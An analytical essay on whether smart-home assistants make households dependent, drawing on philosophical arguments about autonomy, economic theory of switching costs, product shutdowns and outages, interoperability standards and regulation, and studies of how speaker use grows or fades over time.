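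Danaher accepts that people are likely to get worse at a task they hand over, but argues that this matters only if the task was worth being good at. He found budgeting "mind-numbingly boring" and had failed at it several times. After his bank began to sort his spending automatically and suggest ways to save, he stopped keeping a running total in his head and saved more money every month. To turn this sort of loss into a general objection, Carr would have to show that it spreads to other kinds of thinking, or that it destroys some ability people especially value.

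Carr and others argue that the internet has already made people distracted, and that assistants will make this worse. Danaher takes this seriously but argues that assistants could also have the opposite effect. People who are short of money or time tend to fixate on the shortage, which leaves them less able to think about anything else. An assistant that handled some of their bills and appointments could restore some of that capacity. This argument is promising, but it depends on the assistant reducing the number of things they have to worry about.

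Danaher also separates tasks people do for the result from tasks they value doing. Splitting a restaurant bill is worth doing only for the right answer, but he wants to keep reading philosophy himself. Messages to a partner can be either kind. Anyone or anything can send a text saying that the train has arrived. An affectionate message is valuable partly because the sender was thinking of the other person when they sent it. Someone could schedule sincere messages in advance, but he thinks people should sometimes be there to say these things themselves.

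For a task that matters only for its result, the remaining danger is losing access to the devices, which he calls being "decoupled" from them. He thinks total disconnection is rare enough that keeping up old skills as insurance may waste effort. He advises people to keep practising if the risk is high or the task is valuable in itself.

That is reasonable for budgeting, but he was bad at it before the bank helped, so he had little skill to lose. The previous section's meal planner, who was already good at the job, has more to lose. A household is also much more likely to lose one service, through an expired subscription or a forgotten password, than to lose all of them at once, although these smaller failures are usually easier to fix.

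### Whether assistants make people less free

Another objection is that assistants weaken autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. One version is that they weaken the link between what people choose and what happens. Danaher imagines telling his partner that he has done the vacuuming when a robot did it. He can take credit for buying the robot, but not for the clean floor. Following Whitehead, he is happy to give up that sort of achievement to save his effort for something better.

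The harder version is that assistants shape the choices themselves. Here he uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, which requires reasons the person can understand, an adequate range of good options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation.

A user may have no idea why an assistant recommended a particular recipe. Danaher thinks this does little harm if the user still considers several suggestions, or at least knows why they trust the assistant. He sees a serious problem only when deferring to it becomes completely automatic. Assistants may even improve people's options by cutting a thousand films down to five they might want to watch.

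Manipulation worries him most. An assistant can keep adjusting what it offers as it learns what a person responds to, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "hypernudging", and the company behind it may not want what its customer wants. He replies that outside influences have always shaped people's preferences. For centuries the Church had more influence over ordinary Europeans' choices than any technology company has now. Users can also stop using an assistant if they don't like how it affects their lives, and he regards them as the best judges of whether a choice has made them happy. He still thinks some of the risks need regulation.

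This is a fair answer for the assistants of 2018, which mostly suggested options and left people to choose. Danaher's argument relies on people making that choice. But an assistant such as Alexa+, which Amazon says can find and book a repairer by itself, may never show the customer the options. Being a good judge of their own happiness does little to help customers notice that another repairer was cheaper.

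His most unusual argument is about habits. A person who switches off the hall light without thinking has also automated a task, in their own head, and nobody regards this as a threat to freedom. So critics of assistants have to explain why unthinking behaviour is harmless when it comes from a habit and harmful when it comes from a machine. Bauer and Dubljević (2019), in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, reply that habits and devices are less alike than he assumes. They argue that people need many automatic habits to act autonomously at all, and that the same is not true of automatic devices.

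Danaher had anticipated part of this reply. He pointed out that habits can also come from outside, as when people in a hierarchical society learn to defer to their supposed superiors. But habits and automated systems differ in who can change them. The habit of switching off the hall light works in any house, even during a power cut. A company can alter or withdraw an automated light overnight, and the person who relies on it may find out only when the light doesn't come on.

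## The view that suppliers create the dependence, and whether households can leave

Some people think the real problem with household automation is the company's power to change or withdraw what it has sold. On their view, a family can talk to a smart speaker forty times a day without becoming trapped, unless switching to another is so hard that the family puts up with things that would otherwise make it leave. Economists call this lock-in, and they use the term "switching costs" for the money, time and effort needed to change suppliers.

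### What it costs to leave

The economist Paul Klemperer developed much of the standard theory of switching costs. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) separated transaction costs, such as those of closing an account, from the cost of learning to use a new product and from costs that firms create on purpose, such as loyalty schemes. His survey *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs* (1995) added the need for compatibility with equipment people already own, which is probably the largest switching cost in a smart home.

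Suppose a household has ten devices that cost £40 each and don't work with another company's system. Setting up replacements, rewriting the heating rules and teaching everyone the new commands takes six hours, which the household values at £15 an hour. Leaving costs £400 in devices and £90 in time, or £490. If a rival offers the same service on the same terms, the present supplier can make its own terms worse by nearly £490 before the household would gain by switching. Over five years that is about £8 a month. The supplier could charge this as a subscription, or make the service worse by the same amount through advertisements, slower answers or a weaker privacy policy.

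The American company Wink had sold smart-home hubs with no monthly fee, but in May 2020 it gave owners a week to start paying a subscription of $4.99 a month or lose its app, voice control and automations. After complaints, it postponed the charge until July. Many owners could switch fairly cheaply because other hubs supported the same radio standards as Wink's. They could keep their lamps, but they had to buy a new hub and pair everything again.

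Lock-in does not always leave customers worse off overall. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* that firms have reason to compete now for customers who will be stuck later. In the simplest two-period case, a firm spends c per period to supply a customer, and a customer who switches pays s to do so. Firms compete the price down to c − s in the first period, then charge c + s in the second, when customers are stuck. Ignoring interest, a customer who stays pays 2c in total, the same as if switching were free.

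The early market for smart speakers looked a bit like this. Singh (2026), in *Google just pushed me one step closer to ditching Google Home*, recalls that small Google and Amazon speakers were often sold very cheaply to get people to put one in every room. But a discount can hardly cancel the whole £490 in the example. The devices cost only £400, so the supplier would have to give them away and add £90 in cash or free service, and some people would take the cash and never use the speakers. The argument also holds only if buyers can foresee the worse terms.

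The £490 figure applies only if all the devices are new. If the household bought ten together and each lasts ten years, the cost of leaving falls steadily to at most £90 at the end. If it bought one a year instead, the devices are always half worn out on average, so leaving always costs about £290. Many people probably buy their devices this way, so lock-in can build up through small, sensible purchases even in a home where nobody has lost any skills.

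### Leaving for another supplier, or for none

A household that dislikes its supplier can also give up automation and go back to the wall switches. Suppose the automations are worth £50 a year more to the residents than doing the same jobs by hand, or £250 over five years. The residents would then unplug everything long before the terms got £490 worse. The supplier can worsen the terms only until the cheaper way of leaving becomes worthwhile.

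A family can therefore be locked into one brand of light bulb without being dependent on it, because the light switches still work. The habit view and the supplier view are also more closely connected than their supporters tend to admit, because if the residents have thrown out the old boiler timer, or forgotten how to program it, going back is harder and the supplier can demand more.

The social critic Ivan Illich worried about cases where people have no alternative to return to. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he called it a "radical monopoly" when a type of product crowds out every other way of meeting a need, whichever brand people buy. His main example was the car. In a city built around driving, such as Los Angeles, people can hardly choose to walk, even though they can choose between makes of car.

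The equivalent at home would be a landlord who fits locks without keyholes, or heating without wall controls. A tenant might be able to choose from five apps but not be able to use a key. More competition between suppliers would help with the problem Klemperer describes, but it would not help this tenant. Smart locks are still uncommon enough that keys will not disappear soon, but that does not help people whose buildings have already switched.

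### When the supplier replaces the assistant

Amazon and Google have treated the way back from their new assistants very differently.

Amazon was the first to make upgrades compulsory. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on 30 December that the company was automatically moving Prime members' Echo speakers to Alexa+, after months of offering it as an option. The upgrades drew wider attention in January 2026. Amazon told members in a notice, which Vice reproduced, that the change "won't require any action from you". Members could not refuse in advance, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*, but could undo the change afterwards by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+".

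Leaving Alexa+ can take only one spoken sentence. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* explains that the speaker then returns to the original Alexa, but with Follow-Up Mode on, and the owner has to turn that off separately. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* describes Reddit users whose speakers ignored the command, and a handful whose speakers responded by explaining the upgrade's benefits. One user in Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) went back to the old Alexa, complained of a flood of advertisements, and returned to Alexa+ to escape them.

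These complaints can't show how often attempts to leave failed, and leaving evidently worked for others. *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), a German column published by mobiFlip in November, describes a request for a certain brightness from a certain lamp, to which Alexa+ responded by trying to turn up the heating. The columnist went back to the old version after a week.

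He did not leave Amazon, though, and Amazon decides how long the old Alexa stays available. The new version, Alexa+, also makes Prime harder to cancel. Amazon (2026) says that customers use Alexa+ more than twice as much as its predecessor, and that the full service is free with Prime and otherwise costs $19.99 a month. A family that gets used to it and then cancels Prime would have to pay about $240 a year to keep it.

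Alexa+ does not support switching between accounts, so Amazon suggests that either every adult in a family upgrade or the household put its devices under one account. Using one account is simpler, but it can cause problems if a couple separates and the account holder moves out.

*Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026) quotes Google's announcement that it will retire Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027. Reports of an earlier date concern phones, which began losing Assistant on 4 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google is killing Assistant on phones September 4*. Households can keep Assistant on their speakers until August 2027, but Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* states that a home that has switched to Gemini cannot switch back. The switch applies to everyone in the home at once, and compatible devices added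 later will also use Gemini.

One resident can therefore make a permanent choice for all the passenger users in the house. A Reddit user quoted in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) planned to get around the rule by setting up a second "home" in the app. The user liked Gemini and never tried this workaround, which would presumably have meant adding all the devices again.

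Other people lost devices or features they had been using. In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush (2026) found that most of his equipment carried over, but one cheap smart plug stopped working. His JBL smart display stayed on a reduced version of Assistant that understood fewer requests, and he warned owners of Sonos speakers that some of their commands could break completely. In *How does Google Assistant’s shutdown affect your future smart home plans?*, Walker (2026) quoted one reader who could no longer run a good-morning routine and another who had to replace working voice commands with automations.

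The replacement worsens users' terms only if the new assistant is worse, and opinion on that has been shifting. Several of the users Steele quotes found Gemini much faster after an update in November. In a poll of 64 readers that Walker published, about 60% of those who had already moved to Gemini said it had improved, while a third said it was as bad as ever. Readers who vote in polls about Google speakers are not typical users, but the result does not suggest that users are generally stuck with an assistant they dislike.

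Google also made staying with Assistant less attractive. It began removing features in 2024, telling owners it was "turning off certain underutilized Assistant features". Steele describes a further round in 2025 as an attempt to move people to Gemini. In the textbook theory, a supplier worsens its terms because customers can't easily go to a rival. Google was instead worsening one of its products so that customers would move to another, and its rules made the move permanent.

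A supplier can also remove an option that hardly anyone uses. Until 2025, owners of three Echo models could have the speaker process their commands itself instead of sending the recordings to Amazon. WashU's *How Alexa is listening* reports that Amazon withdrew this option and said very few English-speaking customers had used it. The change did not affect the average household. But the few who used the option may have bought their Echo for its privacy, and a company risks little by disappointing a small group of customers who have already paid.

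### When the supplier switches a service off

In October 2025 Google ended support for the first two generations of its Nest Learning Thermostat. The households Yang and Newman studied had installed the first-generation model more than a decade earlier. *Smart home becomes a harder sell*, in The Irish Times, explains that owners could still set the heating on the device but lost remote control, the link to Google's assistant and the feature that detects whether anyone is home. Someone who always turned the dial by hand would barely have noticed, but the owner of a holiday house that stands empty in January may have bought the thermostat solely to check the temperature from a distance.

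Thermostats come off rather well in comparison with some other shutdowns:

| Product | Service ended | What stopped | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolv hub | May 2016 | The whole hub | Work the lamps and locks by hand, or buy another hub |
| Insteon lights and switches | April 2022, without warning | App and voice control | Use the wall switches |
| Early Nest thermostats | October 2025 | Remote control and presence sensing | Set the heating on the device |
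| An Irish columnist's car charger | November 2025 | App, charging schedules, link to solar panels | Plug in the car |
| Belkin's Wemo plugs and switches | January 2026 | App and remote control | Press the button, or use Apple's HomeKit if they had set it up in time |

The Irish Times columnist had chosen the car charger five years earlier for the features it lost. The charger did not meet rules the United Kingdom introduced in 2022. Those rules did not apply in Ireland, but the manufacturer decided the app was no longer worth running. The columnist lost Wemo plugs a couple of months later and called that a minor inconvenience in comparison.

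None of these shutdowns is lock-in as Klemperer means it, because the company forces its customers to leave and they can then buy from anyone. They lose part of the money they have already spent and whatever they had arranged around the feature. A group of Insteon's customers bought the business in June 2022 and restarted it, which suggests that some had come to depend on the system a good deal, or were at least very fond of it.

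In nearly every case in the table, people could fall back on a switch, button or dial, because the manufacturer had added a connection to an appliance that already worked by hand. The Revolv hub could not be used by hand, so it became useless. It seems useful to check whether a device has manual controls before buying it.

It is much harder to check how long the connection will last. In November 2024, US Federal Trade Commission staff reviewed the web pages for 184 connected products and found that nearly 89% did not say how long the maker would provide software updates. This undermines the argument that early discounts make up for lock-in. A £200 thermostat costs £20 a year if its smart features last ten years and £40 a year if they last five, and a shopper who can't tell which it will be can't ask for a lower price to reflect the shorter life. Owners of some products don't know either.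 When Google stopped selling the Nest Mini and Nest Audio speakers, it kept supporting them but did not say when support would end, according to eWeek's *Google Retires Nest Mini and Nest Audio*.

### When the service fails for a day

On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to thousands of other companies, tested how dependent many households were. Automated software that updates the internet addresses of one of the company's databases left an important address blank, and much of the internet had problems for around fifteen hours.

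Alexa speakers stopped responding. Doorbells and cameras from Ring, which Amazon also owns, went offline. Some owners of Eight Sleep's heated and cooled beds, which cost more than $2,000, found them too hot or stuck at an angle. Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and the company soon added a way to control the bed over Bluetooth when its servers are down.

Light switches, keys and thermostat dials worked as usual, as did systems that send commands within the house rather than through a distant server. For most people the day was only a nuisance, which is roughly what those who think household delegation is harmless would have predicted.

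Alarms were an exception, because a backup only helps people who know in time that they need it. Some people's Alexa alarms did not go off. A cook notices at once when the speaker doesn't answer, but someone who relies on it to wake them up may sleep on and miss a train, even with three other clocks in the room.

The outage raises another problem for the supplier view. Switching brands would not have helped a household whose new brand also rented its computers from Amazon. Someone who had deliberately bought a doorbell, a bed and a speaker from different companies could have lost the use of all three the same morning.

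A day is also too short to reveal the more serious kinds of dependence. Most people can manage without almost anything for a day, so a one-day outage does not show whether a disabled resident could get a carer's visits back, or what a household would do about heating after a week.

### What makes leaving easier

The most practical remedy so far is Matter, a technical standard that Apple, Google, Amazon, Samsung and many smaller companies developed and first released in 2022. A Matter lamp can take commands from any of the big companies' systems, and from several at once. The commands travel over the home network, so basic control doesn't require the manufacturer's servers. The Irish Times lists locks, plugs, bulbs, thermostats and sensors among the products Matter covers, and a version released in November 2025 added cameras.

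What carries across is the device and its basic functions, such as turning on, dimming, locking or holding a temperature. The routines do not, because they belong to the system the household is leaving. Nor do room names, the history of past readings, or special features that only the maker's own app offers. In the example of the ten devices, Matter removes the cost of new equipment but leaves the six hours:

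| Devices that work elsewhere | New devices | Set-up | Cost of leaving | Per month over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £400 | £90 | £490 | £8.17 |
| Five | £200 | £90 | £290 | £4.83 |
| All ten | £0 | £90 | £90 | £1.50 |

This nearly solves the problem for a household with ten lamps. A home with 40 automations might need a quarter of an hour to rebuild each one, which is ten hours or £150, and Matter would not reduce that. The new assistants might, since rewriting a rule is quicker when someone can describe it in a sentence. But a family that leaves an assistant after two years would lose more than a list of rules, because the assistant would also have learned their preferences.

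Schedules can technically be moved from one app to another. Google is closing the old Nest app on 25 January 2027, and *Google Is Shutting Down the Nest App and Assistant on Speakers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that owners' schedules and settings will transfer automatically to the Google Home app, though saved video clips will not. Google has much less reason to build a transfer to Amazon's app.

A shared standard like Matter is harder to withdraw than one company's promise. In 2019 Google announced that it was winding down Works with Nest, the programme through which other companies' products connected to Nest devices, and directed developers to a programme built around Google Assistant instead. Google is now phasing out Assistant too. But many older devices will never support Matter, and the standard doesn't oblige manufacturers to keep fixing bugs in products they have lost interest in. In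 2026 it helps most with ordinary, recently bought equipment, which was already the cheapest to replace.

Households can also run the system themselves. Home Assistant, free software that runs on a small computer in the home, can control thousands of kinds of device, often without any company's servers. Its developers estimated in 2025 that about two million households used it. After Google ended remote control for the early Nest thermostats, the developer Cody Kociemba released unofficial software that restored it.

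This largely removes the dependence on the supplier, but somebody has to keep the system running. In many homes that will be one enthusiast, and everyone else will depend on them. A passenger user who could have called Amazon's customer service may have nobody to ask if the enthusiast leaves or dies. An app on the wall tablet doesn't help much if only one person knows the password to the computer that runs the system.

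European regulators have worked on this problem longer than most. The European Commission opened an inquiry into internet-connected consumer devices in 2020, gathered information from more than 200 companies, and published its final report in January 2022. Companies complained that Google, Amazon and Apple controlled the assistants and operating systems that other firms' devices had to work with, and that some terms discouraged manufacturers from offering more than one assistant on the same device. They also objected to how much the assistants' owners learned about their customers. The concern has since spread to other companies' AI agents. Constantin (2026), for example, reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that Amazon had kept Meta's agent out of its store.

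The inquiry did not itself change any company's terms, but it contributed to the Digital Markets Act, which lets the Commission impose extra duties on very large "gatekeeper" companies. The Act covers voice assistants in principle, but none was among the first 22 services the Commission made subject to it in September 2023.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given people a right to the data their connected products generate, and they can ask for it to be sent to another company. Since 12 September 2026, makers have also had to design new products so that owners can easily access the data. But the Act bars gatekeepers, including Google, Amazon and Apple, from receiving data through these requests, because legislators did not want to make them stronger. The Act therefore gives little help to a family moving from a small company's system to Google's, which is presumably one of the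 more common moves.

Data is also only part of what the family needs. Someone whose thermostat loses its app could download five years of temperature readings and still have no app. It's also unclear whether a heating rule the owner wrote counts as data the product generated. The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, comes closer to addressing the gap the Federal Trade Commission found. From December 2027, it will generally require makers to provide security updates for at least five years and to tell buyers when they will stop, but a maker could do both and still close the app.

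### Whether people leave

Reliable figures for how many households change smart-home supplier are hard to find. When Grush asked Android Authority's readers about their plans after the Assistant announcement, 28% said they were moving to another platform, 21% were staying with Google and 10% were giving up smart speakers. Only 29 people had voted, so those shares are about eight, six and three people, and they were describing intentions. Singh, who had used Google speakers for nearly ten years, wrote in June that he was seriously considering Amazon's. He liked Amazon's wider range but regretted that its displays lacked YouTube. Considering a switch is easier than making one, and a writer who reviews gadgets for a living probably finds switching easier than most people do.

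Economists have measured switching costs better for other household services. In *Measuring Consumer Switching Costs in the Television Industry* (2016), Oleksandr Shcherbakov used American viewers' choices to estimate switching costs equivalent to $109 for cable customers and $186 for satellite customers. These figures include effort and reluctance as well as equipment, and they are of the same order of magnitude as the cost of leaving in the table above.

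Blaming suppliers alone is harder in the British energy market, where switching electricity company requires no new devices and very little time. Yet the Competition and Markets Authority found in 2016 that about 70% of the six largest suppliers' household customers were on expensive default tariffs, and that they could have saved over £300 by switching. If switching takes an hour and a household values that hour at £15, not switching means giving up £300 to avoid £15 worth of effort. Habit, inattention and distrust of the alternatives probably explain why these customers didn't switch.

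Alexa+ could provide a cleaner test than anything available so far, because members can go back to the previous assistant with one sentence. If many people disliked the upgrade but very few undid it, that would count against the idea that easy exits are enough. The test would need both the share of members who went back and a survey of what the rest thought of the new assistant. A low share alone would be ambiguous, because people who are happy with an upgrade also stay.

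An easy exit can do some good even if only some customers are ready to leave. If a company must offer everyone the same terms, a minority who watch those terms closely and would leave can protect customers who never check them. That protection weakens when the company can treat customers differently. A smart-home company can often see who has opened the cancellation page, so it could offer better terms only to those customers.

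## Does use of home assistants grow or fade over time?

If dependence builds up through habit, people should use a home assistant at least as much after a year as they did in the first month, and for more kinds of task. If household delegation is harmless, they should try many things at first, keep the few that are useful, and give up the assistant if none are. People who blame suppliers would expect use to change when the company changes the product, and some people to keep an assistant they no longer like because replacing it costs too much. Their view doesn't require either of the first two patterns.

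The view that home assistants are harmless and the view that they create dependence can predict the same pattern of use. Someone who soon settles into asking for music, timers and the weather, and still does so three years later, may have sensibly kept what works or may have formed a firm habit. Use that kept spreading to new tasks for years would be easier to interpret, and would suggest that the harmless view underestimates the risk.

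Nearly all the detailed research dates from before assistants ran on large language models, so it may be a poor guide to what people do with Alexa+ or Gemini.

### Usage logs

Amazon and Google keep logs of what people ask their speakers, and owners can share these logs with researchers. The logs are more reliable than memory, since few people could recall how many timers they set several months ago.

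Bentley and colleagues (2018) analysed 65,499 commands from 88 homes with Google Home speakers, over an average of 110 days per home. In some areas, people's commands grew longer as they tried new ways of asking, but they explored few new topics. In their review of earlier research, *The Use of Smart Home Speakers by the Elderly*, Purao, Hao and Meng (2021) report that the median household gave 4.1 commands a day and that 40% of requests were for music.

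Ammari and colleagues (2019) added 193,665 Alexa commands from 82 users, covering an average of 210 days per user. Only the Alexa data are new, because their Google Home data are the same 65,499 commands. They found that people used both speakers mainly for music, hands-free searches and controlling other devices. Controlling devices, mostly turning lights on and off, made up about 17% of Alexa commands and 10% of Google Home commands.

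On days when they used their speakers, Alexa users gave an average of 18.2 commands and Google Home users gave 23.2. Across all days in the logs, the averages were only about 11 and 7, so the speakers probably went unused on many days. Google Home's median was 4.1, below its average of 7, probably because a few homes gave far more commands than the rest.

Sciuto and colleagues recruited speaker owners from an online forum for a study that Purao and colleagues also describe. After experimenting for a while, their households gave about the same number of commands each week. But people who had stopped using their speakers were unlikely to volunteer their logs, so the study may have missed households whose use faded.

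Purao and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with people who had no speaker. They installed Amazon Echos in the homes of eight retired people near Boston, one of whom dropped out, and followed the other seven for 178 to 413 days. In most homes, use peaked in the first few months and then declined. The homes averaged 2.9 interactions a day over the whole period but 5.9 on days with any use, which suggests that the speakers went unused on about half of days.

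Use varied widely between homes. One recorded 254 interactions in 360 days, or about five a week. Another stopped using its speaker for 92 days and then started again. But one household used its speaker more over time, and its longest run of daily use (45 days) came towards the end. The study covered only seven homes, too few to show how rare such an increase is.

To protect people's privacy, the researchers had also switched off shopping and other functions that needed personal details, which made these speakers less useful than ordinary ones. More than a quarter of the 6,833 recorded interactions contain only the word "Alexa", probably because the person paused before finishing the request. The count therefore depends a good deal on where one interaction ends and the next begins.

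*He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020) has the longest logs, averaging 58 weeks. It covers 38,465 commands from 18 American families with Google Home speakers, and includes separate interviews with parents and children. Families gave an average of 37 commands in weeks when they used the speaker, but the average family had 15 weeks with no commands, about a quarter of the period. In some of these weeks families were on holiday, and in others they had lost interest, found nothing to use the speaker for, or taken a break from technology.

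The kinds of commands adults gave changed little. They kept trying new ones but seldom made them part of their routine. Children's use changed more. One boy, 13 at the time of the study, mostly played games with the speaker in the first year, then moved on to using it for alarms, the weather, music and controlling other devices.

One family unplugged their speaker because they weren't sure what it was for and worried that it was always listening. Nobody used it between the fifth week and the thirtieth, so anyone who checked the log in week 20 would have concluded that the family had abandoned it. But they later started using it again, and the mother told the researchers, "But now, we are hooked to it."

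Another family bought a Google Home to play music and soon bought many other smart devices. By the time of the interview, the speaker controlled the thermostat, fan, lights and security system. "My house is functioning because I have Google Home placed everywhere," the father said. This is the best example in any of the logs of a family delegating more over time. Garg and Sengupta found that families generally controlled more devices by voice as they bought more of them, so the growth came from buying devices as well as from habit. A few families already owned smart devices and bought the speaker to control them all from one place.

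The father said he could not imagine managing all those devices without voice commands, but he presumably still had their apps and switches, so his remark doesn't establish that he was dependent.

### Who gives up, and why

Amazon has data on far more homes than any researcher, and in 2021 Bloomberg reported on its internal documents about Alexa. According to *Leaked Internal Amazon Docs Show Users Quickly Tire of Smart Speakers* (Ted, 2022), the documents showed that in some years 15% to 25% of new users were no longer active in their second week. A 2019 document recorded that adding features had not increased overall engagement. Amazon replied that the figures were outdated or inaccurate and that use was growing. Both accounts could be true, because total use can rise as more homes buy speakers, even if use per home does not.

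Users who are inactive in the second week also haven't necessarily given up, as the family that unplugged its speaker for half a year shows. Trajkova and Martin-Hammond have better evidence, because nearly all the older adults in their focus groups had owned an Echo for at least a year. Of the 38 participants, 7 used it daily, 24 used it a little, 5 had given it up and 2 had never adopted it.

Trajkova and Martin-Hammond count limited use as a kind of non-use, so they class 29 of the 36 owners as non-users, even though 31 of the 36 still used the speaker. One limited user mostly played music and always gave the same few commands, and seems to have worked out what the speaker was useful for.

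People who had cut back or stopped using their speakers often could not find a use worth the trouble. Some questioned the speaker's value because of their beliefs about their own abilities, and others found it hard to share with the person they lived with. The owners had all volunteered for the scheme, and most had positive attitudes towards computers, so a dislike of technology doesn't explain the result. But their retirement community had provided the speakers, and people probably find it easier to give up something they didn't pay for.

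For *Rejection of innovations*, Vrain, Wilson and Andrews surveyed 995 people in the United Kingdom in 2019 and again in late 2020. The survey covered 16 digital products and services that could reduce carbon emissions, and asked each person in detail about one of them. Of the 350 people who were using the one they were asked about in 2019, 168 (48%) had stopped by the second survey.

Smart heating, lighting and appliances were among the 16, but too few people used each for the paper to give separate rates. The closest available comparison is between products and services. The paper's percentages imply that about 38% of product users and 58% of service users had stopped, which makes service users about 1.5 times as likely to have stopped. Vrain and colleagues describe services as 2.24 times more likely to be dropped, but that figure is an odds ratio.

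Even the 38% figure includes electric cars, e-bikes and home batteries, so it is not a smart-home rate. It also seems very high for products that can cost thousands of pounds and that people seldom get rid of within about 15 months. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question in one of the surveys.

In the survey, people who had stopped had better digital skills than those who continued, so difficulty with the technology was probably not the main reason they stopped. Their opinion of the product or service's convenience and practicality had fallen further, and 35% had seen their finances get worse, compared with 24% of those who continued.

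Garg and Kim (2018), in *An Exploratory Study for Understanding Reasons of (Not-)Using Internet of Things*, come closer to a rate for home devices. They surveyed 489 Americans who had chosen to use connected devices of various kinds, and counted how many still used them:

| Type of use | Still using | Stopped | Share who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected home (locks, doorbells, garage doors, sensors) | 82 | 16 | 16% |
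| Automation (voice assistants, thermostats, blinds, plugs) | 45 | 12 | 21% |
| Security (cameras, locks, smart watches) | 59 | 17 | 22% |
| Personal data (activity trackers, smart watches) | 213 | 85 | 29% |
| Health (activity trackers, scales, heart-rate monitors) | 254 | 108 | 30% |

People seem to keep home devices longer than fitness trackers, though the survey has little data on home devices and didn't follow everyone for the same length of time. Habits also formed more consistently around fixed devices, such as locks, blinds and thermostats, than around wearable ones. One person found their device convenient because it "functioned by default after installing it once".

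That remark suggests another reason why people keep using fixed devices. Someone has to charge a fitness tracker and put it on, so a person who loses interest stops using it by doing nothing. A smart thermostat keeps running unless its owner makes an effort to stop using it. Continued use of a thermostat is therefore weaker evidence of a habit than continued use of a speaker, which does little until somebody talks to it.

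High abandonment rates for wearable devices don't tell us much about homes. For *Why We Use and Abandon Smart Devices*, Koehler, Lazar and colleagues recruited 17 people at a technology company and let each spend up to $1,000 on smart devices towards a personal goal. Within two months, the participants had abandoned almost 80% of what they bought. But they had mostly bought activity trackers, heart-rate watches and posture sensors, and nobody had bought a thermostat, lock or lamp.

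### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Amazon's recent figures suggest instead that use grows. In October, Amazon (2026) said that "hundreds of millions of customers" had been talking to Alexa two to three times more since it introduced the new versions. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) reported in July that customers who upgrade to Alexa+ increase their use of smart-home controls by nearly 50% in the first month, and set up twice as many routines, which are automations that carry out one or more actions at a set time or on a command.

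If the increase lasts, it will be the strongest evidence so far that use of these assistants can grow. But these announcements don't make clear how long it lasts or who is being compared with whom. Suppose the old assistant has 100 customers, of whom 20 enthusiasts give 60 commands a week each and the other 80 give 10 each, for an average of 20. If only the enthusiasts upgrade and their behaviour doesn't change, users of the new assistant will average three times as many commands as the old assistant's customers did.

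This could have explained much of the increase at the start of the year. According to Amazon, millions of people had asked for early access to Alexa+, and tens of millions joined the programme. Amazon has since automatically upgraded many Prime members who never asked for it. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* credits these upgrades with "instant scale".

Amazon's figures suggest that at least some of the increase is real. Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* (2026) reported an increase of two to three times in January, when Alexa+ had tens of millions of users, and Amazon was still giving the same range in October. If the increase came only from enthusiasts, it should have shrunk as less enthusiastic people joined.

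The two groups may not be comparable, because Amazon's October total is for "the new Alexa experiences", which could include its shopping assistant. More than 350 million shoppers had used that assistant within a year, according to Customer Experience Dive (2026). People who used it to compare products have not necessarily changed how they use their home speakers.

More conversation doesn't necessarily mean more delegation either. The old Alexa answered most requests in one turn, whereas people can chat with Alexa+ about the news or spend several turns choosing a restaurant. A request that someone has to repeat because it failed may also count twice.

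The smaller rise in smart-home use suggests that conversation accounts for most of the increase. Suppose a household gives 100 commands, 17 of them to control devices, as in the older Alexa logs. If the total rises to between 200 and 300 while device control rises by half, only about 8 or 9 of the 100 to 200 extra commands control devices, and the rest are questions, music, chat and other requests. The 50% figure also covers only the first month, when people might experiment most. A twelfth-month figure would be much more useful.

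Amazon has a commercial interest in these numbers. It published the July figures while encouraging other companies to build services for Alexa+, and the October figures while launching five new devices. It also told investors that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates, though people who try Amazon's new products may be more likely to join anyway. The figures may be accurate, but Amazon chooses which ones to publish, and these announcements don't include the share of customers who still use Alexa+ after six months.

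Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*, reports that conversations on Amazon's Fire TV have nearly doubled. Every American Fire TV device now has the assistant at no extra cost, so if the figure covers all of them, enthusiasts can't account for much of the increase. The 40% increase in the title may matter more, because it concerns how often people accept the assistant's first suggestion. They could be looking at fewer alternatives, or the suggestions could have improved.

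Independent figures on home assistant use are scarce. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February. About a third had a smart speaker, and roughly one in ten had a thermostat with AI features. About a quarter used chatbots daily, but the findings on speakers cover only ownership, not how often people used them.

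The evidence on Gemini for Home is mostly anecdotal. Steele quotes a Reddit user who had switched to Gemini in 2025 and said that November's update had taken their devices "from unusable to usable". This person had evidently kept the speakers while they worked badly. People who blame suppliers would expect roughly that, but one comment is weak evidence.

### What command counts miss

Studies of current users can make use look stable when it has fallen. Suppose 100 households start by giving 20 commands a week each. A year later, 40 have stopped, 40 give 10 commands a week and 20 give 40. The remaining 60 still average 20, so a researcher who recruits only current users will report no change. A researcher who has followed all 100 from the start will report that the average fell by 40%, to 12.

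This may be why Sciuto and colleagues found stable use while Purao and colleagues found that it mostly declined. The 20 households whose use has doubled matter most for the question of dependence, but neither study's average would show them. If most people lose interest in their speakers, that is good news for them, but it doesn't show whether a family that has put one in every room is becoming dependent.

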